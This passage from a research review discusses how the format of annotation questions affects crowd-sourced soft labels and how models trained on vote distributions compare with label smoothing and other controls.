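| All ten categories | 54 | 22 | 24 |
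| "Truck or not", then "automobile or not" | 62 | 30 | 8 |

The bias can therefore make the leftover mass too large or too small. Collins and colleagues' form displays all ten categories, which suggests the leftover mass will be too large, but it asks for one probability at a time, which suggests it will be too small. If annotators answer two separate yes-or-no questions, their leftover mass shrinks by exactly the fraction λ, whatever their beliefs. Pruning bias would shrink it further, though probably by less than in the fault-tree experiment, because the form shows the other categories.

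Redistribution divides the leftover probability but can't correct how much is left over. Collins and colleagues' reserve γ increases that amount for people who assign all 100% to their top choices. Pruning bias gives a psychological reason for keeping some reserve of this kind.

Spreading the leftover probability evenly also makes the label depend on how finely the designer divided the categories. In the earlier example with truck at 70%, the six animals got 20% between them under T1 uniform, but a single "animal" category would have got 7.5%. A clamped label avoids this if the annotator rules out all the animals. Short candidate lists, like those used for ImageNet, resemble the pruned fault tree. An "anything else" option would help, but annotators would probably give it too little probability.

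### Drawing a distribution, and answering every option

Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay Understanding of Probability Distributions*, tested whether people report a distribution more accurately by building a picture of it. Participants watched a rapid series of numbers and then described what they expected from further draws. Some built a histogram out of 100 markers, while others directly stated figures such as the mean and percentiles. The researchers computed the right answers from the numbers each person had seen. Figures calculated from the histograms were more accurate than those stated directly, both for individuals and for the group average.

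The experiment supports asking for a histogram rather than percentiles, but most annotation forms don't ask for percentiles. It did not compare a histogram with typing a probability beside each label, such as "65" beside "truck". The participants also had frequencies to remember and worked with numbers that have a natural order, whereas an annotator looking at one blurred vehicle has no frequencies to recall and must judge categories with no natural order.

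Survey researchers have compared two question formats that don't ask for numbers, one where people tick options on a list and one where they answer yes or no for every option. Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006) made 16 such comparisons in two web surveys and one paper survey. In all 16, people chose more options when they had to answer each one, and they took longer. The researchers found little sign that people were saying yes to everything.

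A missed tick matters more in a soft label than in most surveys because it gives a plausible category zero probability. But in a typical survey several options can be true of the same respondent, such as reading several newspapers, whereas a blurred digit is only one digit. Requiring an answer for each category might uncover real doubt, or it might prompt people to count remote possibilities they would rightly ignore. The survey results don't show which happens, because they measure how many options people choose and not how well those choices match a known distribution.

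### Guessing what other people would say

Third-person framing relies on people's ability to predict others. Some of the studies in Lichtenstein and colleagues' review tested this ability by asking people to estimate facts about a group, such as how many of 500 students preferred Scotch to bourbon. In Selvidge's study, 10% of the true figures fell outside people's 98% ranges. On two similar questions in Alpert and Raiffa's study, 17% did, which was better than on most other topics. But 39% did on the first day of Schaefer and Borcherding's study, in which students predicted their group's answers.

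People also tend to assume that others resemble them, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed estimated that 62% of other students would agree, while those who refused estimated 33%.

Some projection is reasonable because, as Robyn Dawes pointed out, someone who knows nothing else about a group should treat their own choice as a sample of one. If they initially consider every possible share equally likely, then by Bayes' rule they should expect 2/3 of people to choose the same. Krueger and Clement (1994) found that people project more than this. Their participants estimated how many people would agree with statements from a personality test, and they kept projecting even after the researchers had explained the bias or told them the true figures for earlier statements.

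Even reasonable projection distorts an average. Suppose 70% of annotators see a truck and 30% an automobile, and each predicts that 2/3 of people would agree with them. The average prediction for truck is 0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 57%, however many annotators take part. Annotators who can see that the picture is ambiguous should predict better, and for clear pictures almost everybody can tell that others will agree. The distortion is probably worst when people don't realise that the image can be seen another way.

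### What careful elicitation adds

Statisticians who elicit probabilities from experts, for example about the safety of a new drug, design their procedures to reduce these biases. O'Hagan and colleagues' handbook *Uncertain Judgements* (2006) recommends defining each quantity precisely, training the experts, asking questions in an order that reduces anchoring, and showing the experts what their answers imply so they can revise them. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, which Oakley and O'Hagan developed, experts first judge alone, then discuss their differences with a facilitator, and finally agree on a distribution.

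The early experiments give some support for training people to judge probabilities. After Alpert and Raiffa gave two groups feedback on ten answers, the share of true values outside the groups' 98% ranges fell from 39% to 23%. Schaefer and Borcherding's students improved from 39% to 12% over four sessions. The trained groups still missed several times more often than the expected 2%. Weather forecasters, who get feedback every day, were very well calibrated in several studies and poorly calibrated in another.

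Simple instructions have had mixed results. Selvidge found that 8% of true values fell outside the range people gave when they estimated the middle of their distribution first, and 16% when they estimated the extremes first. Hession and McCarthy urged people to check that their middle range contained half the probability. Most people who adjusted that range narrowed it, which increased their overconfidence.

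Collins and colleagues rescaled answers to total 100%, a method from O'Hagan and colleagues' handbook, but a crowd task could use more of the handbook's methods. Clear definitions would add almost nothing to the cost per image, and neither would a screen that lets annotators see and change the finished distribution, including how the leftover mass will be divided. Practice with feedback needs images with known answers, which a researcher can get by shrinking sharp photographs. At $8 an hour, ten minutes of practice costs $1.33 per person, while labelling 27 images at 32 seconds each costs $1.92. Practice would add about 70% to the cost of a batch, or much less per image if the same people labelled several batches.

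Facilitated discussion is much harder to arrange, since several people would have to be online at once to discuss one small picture. It would also lead the annotators to agree on one distribution, although their disagreement may be part of what the soft label is supposed to record.

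## Experiments that compare question formats

To measure the effect of a question format, researchers have to give different people different forms for the same items. Chung and colleagues made eight forms by combining their four formats (one label, all plausible labels, a ranking and 100 tokens) with first-person and third-person wording. They randomly assigned one form to each of 1,960 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The items were the 40 most ambiguous photographs from FACES, a collection of 2,052 photographs of people displaying an intended emotion. The researchers judged ambiguity by how often earlier viewers had recognised the intended emotion. They collected 30 answers per face for each form, or 9,600 in all.

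Another 500 workers supplied the reference labels, 50 single labels for each face. The researchers scored each form by the Wasserstein distance between its answers and these labels, treating the five possible answers as equally spaced from negative to positive. When they resampled the 50 labels, the new distributions were on average 0.11 away from the original, so even a perfect method would have scored about 0.1 instead of zero.

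### Ticks, ranks and tokens

The table summarises the results for groups of different sizes.

| Answers averaged per face | Effect of the format | Effect of third-person framing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One-label forms did worst | Helped only with ticks |
| 2 | One-label forms did worst | Small overall effect |
| 3 | One-label forms did worst | None detected |
| 10, 15 or 30 | Ticks beat tokens, few other differences | None detected |
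| As many as fit in the time of four single labels | Ticks beat the other formats | None detected |

The best individual answers came from workers who ticked every label they expected others to choose (third-person ticks). These answers were closer to the reference than single labels by 0.55 standard deviations, a medium-sized difference. Six of them matched the reference significantly better than ten first-person single labels, with 40% fewer workers and 21.4% less working time. First-person ticks needed eight answers to do so, with 20% fewer workers but only 3.2% less time. By these figures, a third-person tick answer took about 31% longer than a single label, and a first-person one about 21% longer. The reductions in workers and time are rough estimates, because 30 answers make only three separate groups of ten for each face.

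Tokens took longer than ticks and did worse. To find out why, Chung and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly each answer was spread across the categories. For five categories, it runs from 0 (an even spread) to 0.8 (everything on one category). Token answers averaged 0.62 under both wordings, which is as uneven as a 65/25/10 split. Their unevenness also barely changed with the face. On the researchers' fitted line for first-person tokens, answers average 0.60 for a face whose votes have a coefficient of 0.3, and 0.64 for a face at 0.7. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's subjects also adjusted their probabilities too little when the difficulty of the task changed.

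Workers who used tokens chose the right labels at least as accurately as those who used ticks, and ordered them about as well as those who gave rankings (average rank correlations with the reference were 0.58 to 0.60 for tokens and 0.60 to 0.62 for rankings). The problem was therefore how many tokens they gave each label. The researchers suggest that people give too much weight to the interpretation of a face they notice first, but the researchers did not record the order in which workers filled in the form.

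Uneven first-person answers can be correct. If half the workers are certain that a face is negative and half are certain that it is neutral, every honest answer puts 100% on one label, even though the votes are split 50/50. This explanation doesn't apply to uneven third-person answers, because those workers were predicting the votes.

Ticking labels gives each chosen one the same weight, which removes some of this unevenness. The next table shows the effect for a hypothetical worker who thinks "somewhat negative" is most likely and "neutral" is possible. The votes, from most negative to most positive, are 10/40/35/15/0 for the mixed face and 0/85/15/0/0 for the clear face.

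| Form | Resulting label | Distance, mixed face | Distance, clear face |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 0/100/0/0/0 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Two ticks | 0/50/50/0/0 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Two ranks, weights 5 and 4 | 0/56/44/0/0 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Tokens | 0/80/20/0/0 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Ticks are best for the mixed face and worst for the clear one. The experiment used only ambiguous faces, and even among these, every richer format gained more over a single label as the face became more ambiguous. Single labels did significantly better than a richer format in only one case, when compared with first-person ticks. Chung and colleagues suggest varying the format according to how much disagreement an item is likely to cause. For a dataset like CIFAR-10H, where people agree almost completely on most images, ticks could easily make the average label worse.

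### Predicting other people's answers

Chung and colleagues' general advice to ask how other workers would answer goes further than their evidence. For individual answers, third-person framing made a significant difference only with ticks, and not with single labels, rankings or tokens. At equal total time, it made no significant difference with any format. The case for it rests mainly on an indirect comparison, in which it reduced the number of tick answers needed to beat ten single labels from eight to six. When the researchers compared the two wordings directly, using the time it takes to collect four single labels (enough for about three tick answers of either kind), neither was significantly better. They also acknowledge that people partly rely on their own view when they guess at others', as the false consensus effect would predict.

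Questions about votes have an advantage in this comparison because the researchers made the reference in almost exactly the way that the third-person instructions describe. First-person answers score worse when they express honest doubt that doesn't show up in the votes. The single-label form also has an advantage, since it repeats the question behind the reference and will approach the same distribution as more people answer. Richer formats can therefore do better only when there are few answers, which fits the disappearance of most differences at ten answers. The experiment is good evidence about predicting votes from few answers, but it can't show which form records private doubt most accurately.

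The ranking of question formats could change with a different reference. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared annotators' labels for posts with the emotions that the writers reported. Each post had six annotators, three who shared the writer's age group, gender and racial group, and three who differed on at least two of these. A unanimous vote can be wrong by this standard, and a question format that predicts votes perfectly would reproduce the mistake.

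Predictions can also correct votes instead of replacing them. The "surprisingly popular" algorithm, by Prelec and colleagues, chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. In the truth-serum example, it would choose automobile, although 60% of people voted for truck. *SP-Rank* (2026) applies the idea to rankings. Its 1,152 participants gave 12,384 answers, ranking items themselves and predicting how others would rank them. Methods that used the predictions did better than methods that used votes alone. *SP-Rank* aims to recover a true ranking when most people may be wrong. A researcher who wanted the distribution of opinion in the vehicle example would keep truck at 60%.

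For political material, some researchers ask annotators to predict the answers of a named group. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), annotators predicted what people of two other political identities would find offensive. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) also used this method, called vicarious annotation, and studied agreement within and between groups for both personal answers and predictions. If one group finds a comment offensive and another doesn't, the right answer to "what would 100 workers say?" depends on the mix of workers. Asking about each group separately avoids this problem.

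Asking annotators to consider how others might answer can be useful even if nobody records their predictions. Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues (2023), in *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations*, cite a 2019 experiment by Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju in which asking workers to think about others' possible responses, and making them aware of their own possible biases, reduced bias in subjective judgments. That is a reason to put such a reminder in the instructions, but researchers should still analyse the answers as the workers' own judgments.

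### Confidence and bets on sound recordings

Méndez Méndez and colleagues knew what each of their recordings contained, so they could score the answers. Every positive recording contained a jackhammer along with drilling, an idling engine or both. The negative recordings had no jackhammer but could contain the same two distracting sounds. The researchers randomly assigned 300 people to answer yes or no, to answer yes or no and state their confidence, or to make the bets described earlier. Each person heard 20 of the 200 recordings, so every recording got ten answers per method.

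Individual accuracy on the yes-or-no question was significantly higher with stated confidence (p = 0.008) and with bets (p = 0.022) than with the plain question. The two confidence methods did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.94). Both also raised precision, the share of "yes" answers that were right. Recall, the share of jackhammers that people found, did not change significantly. The statistical test used ranks, so its estimates of 38 and 34 for the gains in accuracy are not percentage points.

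The improvement may have come mostly from the chance to revise answers rather than from the numbers people gave. People in both confidence groups could change their first answer while stating their confidence or betting, and other studies have found that answers improve when people can revise them. A third group that was only asked "are you sure?" would have separated the two explanations. The researchers didn't log the clicks, so they can't say how many people changed their answers.

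The researchers scored the probabilities by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when recordings with a jackhammer get higher probabilities than recordings without one. Individuals did slightly better with stated confidence than with bets, but the difference was just short of significance (p = 0.057). Adjusting for each person's use of the confidence scale made no significant difference.

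The researchers also averaged the answers of groups of one to ten people, in 500 random orders. At every group size, the averaged yes-or-no answers were better in both confidence conditions than in the plain condition, and averaging the probabilities was better still. Stated confidence and bets did about equally well in small groups, but bets did better in larger ones. The researchers give no significance tests for these comparisons.

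They also compared smaller groups with the full group of ten to see how many annotators are needed for a stable average. Averages kept as probabilities agreed with the full group more closely than averages rounded to yes or no, and the researchers conclude that soft labels need fewer annotators. But the small groups were part of the full group, so the comparison measures stability and would not reveal an error that all ten people shared.

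The median time for 20 recordings was 6.53 minutes with the plain question, 7.19 with bets and 7.65 with stated confidence, so bets added only about 2 seconds per recording and stated confidence about 3.4. The researchers estimate that 10% more time improved the yes-or-no labels as much as using two annotators instead of one. The timings are weak evidence, though, because those for the two confidence methods come from 20 additional people each, recruited later because of a data collection error. Mean times also give a different order, with bets the fastest of the three at 6.58 minutes, against 8.41 for the plain question.

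These results seem to contradict the experiment on faces, where numbers added nothing to ticks. Part of the explanation is that ticks can express little on a yes-or-no question, since ticking both answers can only mean 50%. The scoring also differs. The area under the precision-recall curve depends only on the order of the recordings, so an individual's score would stay the same if everyone's 60% became 70% and everyone's 90% became 99%. Wasserstein distance penalises numbers of the wrong size, which was the problem with the tokens. People may well rank items well by how sure they are but misjudge the size of the differences, which a fitted correction could partly repair.

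### Choosing the best and worst meaning

Word meanings are difficult to annotate in any format because dictionaries list meanings that overlap. *Embracing Ambiguity* (Jurgens, 2013) compared three methods on eight words with four to eight meanings each, using 50 sentences per word that three annotators had already rated in a controlled setting. In the first method, ten workers rated how well every meaning fitted the sentence, from 1 to 5. In the second, ten workers ticked the meanings that applied, and ten then rated those with at least three ticks. In the third, called MaxDiff, workers saw three or four meanings at a time and chose the best and the worst fit. Each meaning's score was the number of times workers chose it as best minus the number of times they chose it as worst, rescaled to between 1 and 5.

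The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random answers. The first two columns are averages over the seven words that all the methods covered. The last column compares the combined ratings from two random halves of the workers' answers. Its figure for the 1-to-5 ratings covers all eight words.

| Method | Among workers | Combined ratings with the earlier annotators | Between two halves |
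|---|---|---|---|
| Rate every meaning | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.409 |
| Tick, then rate | 0.19 for ticks, 0.09 for ratings | 0.35 | not reported |
| Choose best and worst | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.815 |

MaxDiff doubled the agreement between halves but hardly changed the match with the earlier annotators. No method could be expected to match them closely, because they agreed with each other at only 0.33 on these words. Some of MaxDiff's consistency may come from the procedure. Jurgens collected at least three choices per meaning, so a word with eight meanings needed at least 24 choices for each sentence. The scoring also gave every meaning with a negative balance the same rating of 1, which removes disagreements about unlikely meanings.

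Comparisons are worth considering for soft labels because people don't have to decide what a "3" means. However, they don't show whether a sentence fits several meanings well or fits none. This matters less when the categories are mutually exclusive, but someone would still have to convert the scores into probabilities. Ticks had no special advantage in this experiment, since workers agreed less about ticks than about ratings and, for most words, took about as long to tick as to rate.

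### Typing an answer or picking it from a list

The question format can also change how much people appear to disagree. Two sentences often have an unstated connection, such as a cause, a contrast or an additional point, and readers may reasonably infer different ones. Annotators can show which one they inferred by inserting a linking phrase such as "as a result". Yung and Demberg (2024), in *On Crowdsourcing Task Design for Discourse Relation Annotation*, used about 6,500 English sentence pairs that had already been labelled this way. Workers had typed a phrase freely and then chosen an unambiguous one to match. Yung and Demberg had workers label all the pairs again by choosing directly from 28 phrases.

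| Measure, about ten workers per pair | Typed freely | Chosen from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 0.353 | 0.460 |
| Share of the most common label | 51% | 40% |
| Different labels per pair | 4.3 | 6.3 |

The combined label was the same under both methods for only 42.5% of the pairs. In one pair, a speaker reports that some members of the European Parliament worried about interfering in a country's affairs, then says the concern is misplaced. The combined label was a plain "and" relation when annotators typed freely and a reason relation when they used the list. It was also a reason relation in the German, French and Czech versions, whose annotators had used a list.

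Differences between the two groups of workers can't fully explain the change, because 91 people took part both times, about three years apart, and their 3,223 repeated judgments shifted in the same direction. All 60 workers with enough data in both rounds used more kinds of relation when they had the list. But some of the additional entropy could be noise, because Yung and Demberg did not repeat the original round's screening, in which researchers checked workers twice along the way and removed those who did poorly.

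The list may help people notice a rare relation they would otherwise have missed, or it may draw them towards options they would rightly have ignored. Fox and Clemen's experiments on displayed categories suggest that some of the second effect is likely. The higher entropy fits both explanations, so it doesn't show that the list produces better distributions. The comparison does show that the ambiguity of two datasets can't be safely compared without checking that their annotators used the same form.

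Pyatkin and colleagues compared the typing method with one in which workers wrote a question about one sentence that the other sentence answers, such as "What is the result of...?". They had ten workers per method annotate each of 1,200 sentence pairs. After they dropped labels with a single vote, the two methods shared at least one label for 88% of the pairs but had identical label sets for only 6%. Average entropy was slightly higher for questions (0.38 to 0.41, depending on text type) than for typed phrases (0.34 to 0.37).

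Some differences between the two methods came from the wording available to workers. The question form included "After what...?", which workers confused with asking what happened afterwards, so they reversed the order of events. Workers who typed phrases often inserted "as a result" where it fitted something within one sentence instead of the link between the two sentences. Additional workers would repeat these errors, and a researcher who saw only the final distribution could easily mistake them for ambiguity in the text. The comparison is also weakened by the use of separately selected groups of 199 and 43 workers for the two methods.

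How often annotators use an option to give more than one label varies by task. Pyatkin and colleagues note that workers labelling word meanings used additional labels, while workers in an earlier study of discourse relations usually declined to add a second one. A blank in an optional second field may therefore reflect the task as well as the annotator's certainty.

### The effect on a trained model

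Few of these experiments trained a model on the answers. Méndez Méndez and colleagues chose the number of recordings so that a classifier could reach about 70% accuracy, but left training on the collected labels for later. Chung and colleagues scored only the labels, as did Jurgens.

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five screen layouts and had them judge whether 3,000 tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Each tweet got three answers per layout. The researchers then trained a version of BERT, a language model, on each layout's answers and tested each model on held-out tweets labeled with the answers from all five layouts. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it.

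| Layout | Offensive, % of answers | Hateful, % of answers | Balanced accuracy, offensive | Balanced accuracy, hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6 | 26.8 | 0.772 | 0.690 |
| Each tweet: hateful, then offensive | 58.8 | 29.6 | 0.792 | 0.704 |
| Each tweet: offensive, then hateful | 58.5 | 28.2 | 0.802 | 0.681 |
| All tweets for hateful, then all for offensive | 54.4 | 33.5 | 0.797 | 0.701 |
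| All tweets for offensive, then all for hateful | 59.0 | 31.8 | 0.794 | 0.696 |

People chose fewer labels when they ticked them on a shared screen than when each question had its own screen, as in Smyth and colleagues' survey experiments. This supports Pavlovic and colleagues' decision to require an answer for every digit, and it suggests a possible drawback of the tick-box format that did so well on faces.

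The effect on the models was smaller. For offensive language, the model trained on the shared-screen answers scored 2 to 3 percentage points below the others. It was at a disadvantage because four fifths of the test answers came from the other layouts, but it also did worst when the researchers tested it on each layout separately. For hate speech, it scored in the middle. Models did not generally do better on answers from the layout they had trained on, so they had not simply learned patterns specific to that layout.

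The method mattered more for discourse relations. Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on distributions of typed phrases and tested how often the models' top prediction matched the majority label from each method. The table also shows the effect of leaving one type of text out of the training data.

| Test texts | Typed phrases | Typed phrases, text type left out of training | Written questions |
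|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 61% | 59% | 51% |
| European Parliament | 52% | 47% | 34% |
| Novels | 57% | 51% | 45% |

Changing the annotation method lowered the match by 10 to 18 points, while removing the text type lowered it by 2 to 6. Some of the larger drop could be due to noisier majority labels from the question method, which had the higher entropy. The result is still a reason not to train a model on labels from one method and test it on labels from another.

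Neither experiment compared probabilities, ranks and ticks as training targets, so these models don't show which kind of soft label to collect. The best format for an individual item may not be the best for a training set. With a fixed budget, a researcher can buy several answers for each face or one answer for each of many more faces, and a model can average out random errors across similar faces. Suppose every face in a large group would split voters 85/15. A model trained on one vote per face will learn roughly 85/15 if it doesn't memorise the votes. If every annotator ticks both labels instead, the model will learn 50/50, and adding more faces won't correct the error.

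## Training on distributions of votes, and what controls show

The format of an annotation question matters for training only if a model learns something from soft labels that it wouldn't learn from hard ones. Vote distributions are the simplest way to test this, because annotators give only single labels and researchers don't have to interpret their probability estimates. The comparison needs good controls, because models trained on hard labels are usually overconfident. Almost any method that lowers their confidence will bring them closer to the human distribution, even without extra annotation.

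### The first results on CIFAR-10H

Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10H, once with the official hard labels and once with the vote distributions. CIFAR-10H covers the images normally used for testing, so they trained on 9,000 of these at a time and tested on the 50,000 normally used for training. They also tested on pictures from other collections that were less and less like the training images. In the most distant collection, ImageNet-Far, gazelles and ibexes counted as deer and zebras as horses.

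The table gives averages over the eight classifiers. The cross-entropy is measured against the official label.

| Test images | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, votes | Cross-entropy, hard labels | Cross-entropy, votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Accuracy rose for every classifier on every test set, but only by a point or two. Pavlovic and colleagues also object that such gains combine the effects of soft labels and corrected majority labels. Training on votes changed confidence more than accuracy, making models much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

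The same pattern held when the researchers altered pixels slightly to mislead the classifiers. Vote training roughly halved the cross-entropy and raised accuracy for five of the eight classifiers. A stronger attack, which repeats the alteration many times, reduced accuracy to 0% for classifiers trained on hard labels and 1% for those trained on votes.

In a second experiment, the researchers first trained each classifier on the 50,000 standard images and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10H with one of several kinds of label. One control was mixup, which blends two images and their hard labels in the same proportion. Another labeled each image with the average vote distribution for its category. The next table shows the cross-entropy against human votes on held-out images for three of the classifiers.

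| Labels used for fine-tuning | VGG | DenseNet | PyramidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official hard labels | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Mixup | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| One average distribution per category | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Each image's own vote distribution | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| One label per epoch, sampled from the votes | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Training on each image's own votes gave a better match than training on the category averages. But the averages, which are ten distributions for the whole dataset, gave 60% to 74% of the improvement over hard labels. On 2,000 new photographs scored against hard labels, the two methods were almost level for VGG (0.51 and 0.49) and DenseNet (0.42 and 0.40), and PyramidNet did better with the averages (0.32 against 0.35). Most of the benefit on new images therefore came from general similarities between categories, such as cats and dogs, rather than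 from differences between individual images.

Fine-tuning on votes also slightly raised cross-entropy on held-out CIFAR-10 images scored against their official labels, for example to 0.17 instead of 0.14 for DenseNet. Lower confidence does little to improve this score for a classifier already trained on 50,000 similar images. The researchers did not try label smoothing or temperature scaling, the easiest ways to lower confidence.

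### Label smoothing against a hundred votes

Later comparisons often left out the same controls. Singh and colleagues trained small classifiers on the fixed outputs of existing text and image models, using three datasets. Training on vote distributions instead of hard labels lowered the KL divergence from the human votes by 32% on ambiguous CIFAR-10H images, 13% on ChaosNLI sentence pairs and 16% on politeness judgments. The abstract gives 32% as the average, but the paper's results average 20%. Accuracy improved only on the sentence pairs, from 51.8% to 55.3%. The experiment can't show how much of the better match would have come from simply reducing the classifiers' confidence.

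Kohli made that comparison on ChaosNLI. He fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model already trained on the same task, on 2,179 sentence pairs and tested it on 467 others. Each hard label was the majority choice among the same 100 votes that made up the soft label, so corrected majority labels can't explain any difference in results. Label smoothing took 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the probability from the hard label and spread it evenly over all three categories.

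| Training | Accuracy | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.769 | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Hard labels, then temperature scaling | 0.769 | 0.212 | 0.491 |
| Smoothing, 5% | 0.765 | 0.199 | 0.489 |
| Smoothing, 10% | 0.762 | 0.182 | 0.487 |
| Smoothing, 20% | 0.764 | 0.175 | 0.483 |
| Smoothing, 30% | 0.774 | 0.177 | 0.460 |
| Smoothing, 50% | 0.775 | 0.201 | 0.446 |
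| Vote distributions | 0.778 | 0.136 | 0.643 |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The best smoothing achieved 57% of the votes' improvement in KL divergence, at no annotation cost. It did not improve entropy correlation, because smoothing ignores how much people disagreed about each pair. With 30% smoothing, for example, every label becomes 80/10/10.

Kohli also divided the test pairs into thirds by how much people disagreed about them. The table shows the KL divergence in each third.

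| Training | Clearest third | Middle third | Most ambiguous third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Smoothing, 30% | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothing, 50% | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Vote distributions | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Smoothing by 50% turns every label into roughly 67/17/17, which is close to how people vote on the most ambiguous pairs. Heavy smoothing did better than the votes themselves on those pairs, but it more than doubled the error on the clearest ones. A researcher could keep the gain without the added error by smoothing only the ambiguous pairs, but would need the votes to identify them.

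The temperature scaling in the first table used majority labels and changed little, because the hard-label model was already well calibrated against them. Kohli gave smoothing a better chance by fitting the temperature to the vote distributions instead. The best smoothed model then reached a KL divergence of 0.161, against 0.127 for the model trained on votes. The entropy correlations hardly changed, at 0.494 for the smoothed model and 0.654 for the model trained on votes.

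Training on vote distributions still gave a higher correlation than the best smoothing (0.577 against 0.417) when the model trained on 80 of the votes for each pair and was tested on the other 20. With RoBERTa, the gap was wider, at 0.615 against 0.366. Vote distributions also raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 74.7% with hard labels to 78.4%, and raised accuracy from 68.4% to 73.9% for a DeBERTa model without the earlier training on inference. Votes therefore seem to help accuracy mainly when the model starts out weaker. All these pairs come from a dataset with a lot of disagreement, and where people agree almost completely, a vote distribution is nearly the same as a hard label.

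### How many votes are enough

Training on 100 votes per item improved on training with hard labels, but few projects can pay for that many votes. Kohli repeated the training with smaller random samples of the votes and measured how much of the improvement remained.

| Votes per pair | KL divergence | Share of the improvement | Entropy correlation | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
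| Hard label | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

The KL divergence levelled off at about 10 votes and the entropy correlation somewhere between 20 and 50. The divergence depends mostly on the share of the largest category, which can be estimated fairly well from a few votes. Entropy also depends on the small categories, which often get no votes in a small sample. If annotators split 62/25/13 on a pair, three of them will all give the same answer about 26% of the time, and the pair will look unambiguous. Across the dataset, entropy calculated from three votes correlated at only 0.44 with entropy calculated from all 100. The correlation was 0.74 with 10 votes and 0.85 with 20.

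These thresholds are approximate even for this dataset. In two of five training runs, it took 20 votes to pass 90% of the improvement in KL divergence. On DICES-990, a set of conversations that people rated as safe or unsafe, three votes gave 90% of the improvement in KL divergence and 62% of the improvement in correlation. With only two categories, there are no further small categories that a few votes could miss.

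A small adjustment can partly make up for having fewer votes. Kohli added a third of a vote to each of the three categories before calculating the shares, so that ten votes split 9/1/0 become 85/12/3 instead of 90/10/0. With ten votes, this lowered the KL divergence from 0.150 to 0.137, almost the same as with 100 votes (0.136 in this set of runs). The correlation rose from 0.594 to 0.617, which could be chance, and stayed below the 0.640 reached with the full set of votes. The adjustment removes zeros that come only from the small sample, much as Collins and colleagues' reserve γ does for categories that an annotator left open.

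Methods for estimating one true label are a poor way to combine the votes. The Dawid–Skene model estimates how reliable each annotator is and then how likely each label is to be the true one. On DICES-350, a related dataset, it gave one label a probability above 99% for 98% of the items. With ten votes per item, its labels had a KL divergence of 4.29 from the full vote distribution, compared with 0.32 for simple counting. This comparison favours counting, because the target was itself a count, but soft labels that are almost always certain don't show how much annotators disagree.

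In the main experiment, early stopping always used all 100 votes for each validation pair, so a project with only ten votes per pair for both training and validation would probably do slightly worse. The number of pairs was also fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether collecting ten votes on each of 2,179 pairs is better than collecting one vote on each of 21,790.

### Training on one vote at a time

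Sampling one label from the votes gives the same expected loss as using the full distribution, and Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested whether sampling also produces an equally good model. They trained an image classifier on 8,000 CIFAR-10H images and tested it on the other 2,000, with ten runs per method. They calculated their entropy correlation from ranks, so it isn't directly comparable with Kohli's.

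| Training labels | Cross-entropy against votes | Accuracy | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.728 | 85.7% | 0.290 |
| Label smoothing | 0.626 | 85.9% | 0.212 |
| Mixup | 0.553 | 88.2% | 0.250 |
| Vote distribution | 0.510 | 86.9% | 0.391 |
| One sampled label per epoch | 0.505 | 87.0% | 0.395 |

Sampled labels and full distributions did not differ significantly on any measure. Mixup, which needs no votes, had the best accuracy, but training on votes gave a much lower calibration error (1.9% against 9.8% for mixup).

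The cross-entropy rose from 0.503 when the researchers kept each sampled label for one epoch (one pass through the training images) to 0.546 for 5 epochs, 0.605 for 10 and 0.669 for 50. One would expect this rise if the network memorises fixed labels.

To simulate a dataset with fewer votes, the researchers drew 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per image from the CIFAR-10H shares. They compared the distributions of these votes with sampled labels and with a method that uses one vote per epoch in a fixed order. The table shows the cross-entropy, averaged over five runs.

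| Votes per image | Vote distribution | Sampled labels | Votes in a fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

Training on single votes did better in every row. The advantage tended to be larger for images whose few votes were further from the full distribution, but this relationship was weak. Perhaps a network trained on the same misleading split in every epoch fits it more closely than one trained on the votes separately.

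The evidence is suggestive at best. With five runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/32, or about 0.031, so no result could have remained significant after correction for the study's 12 comparisons. Training on vote distributions also gave worse results with 50 votes than with 25, which suggests that chance differences between runs are about as large as the differences between methods. Still, trying the method requires no extra votes.

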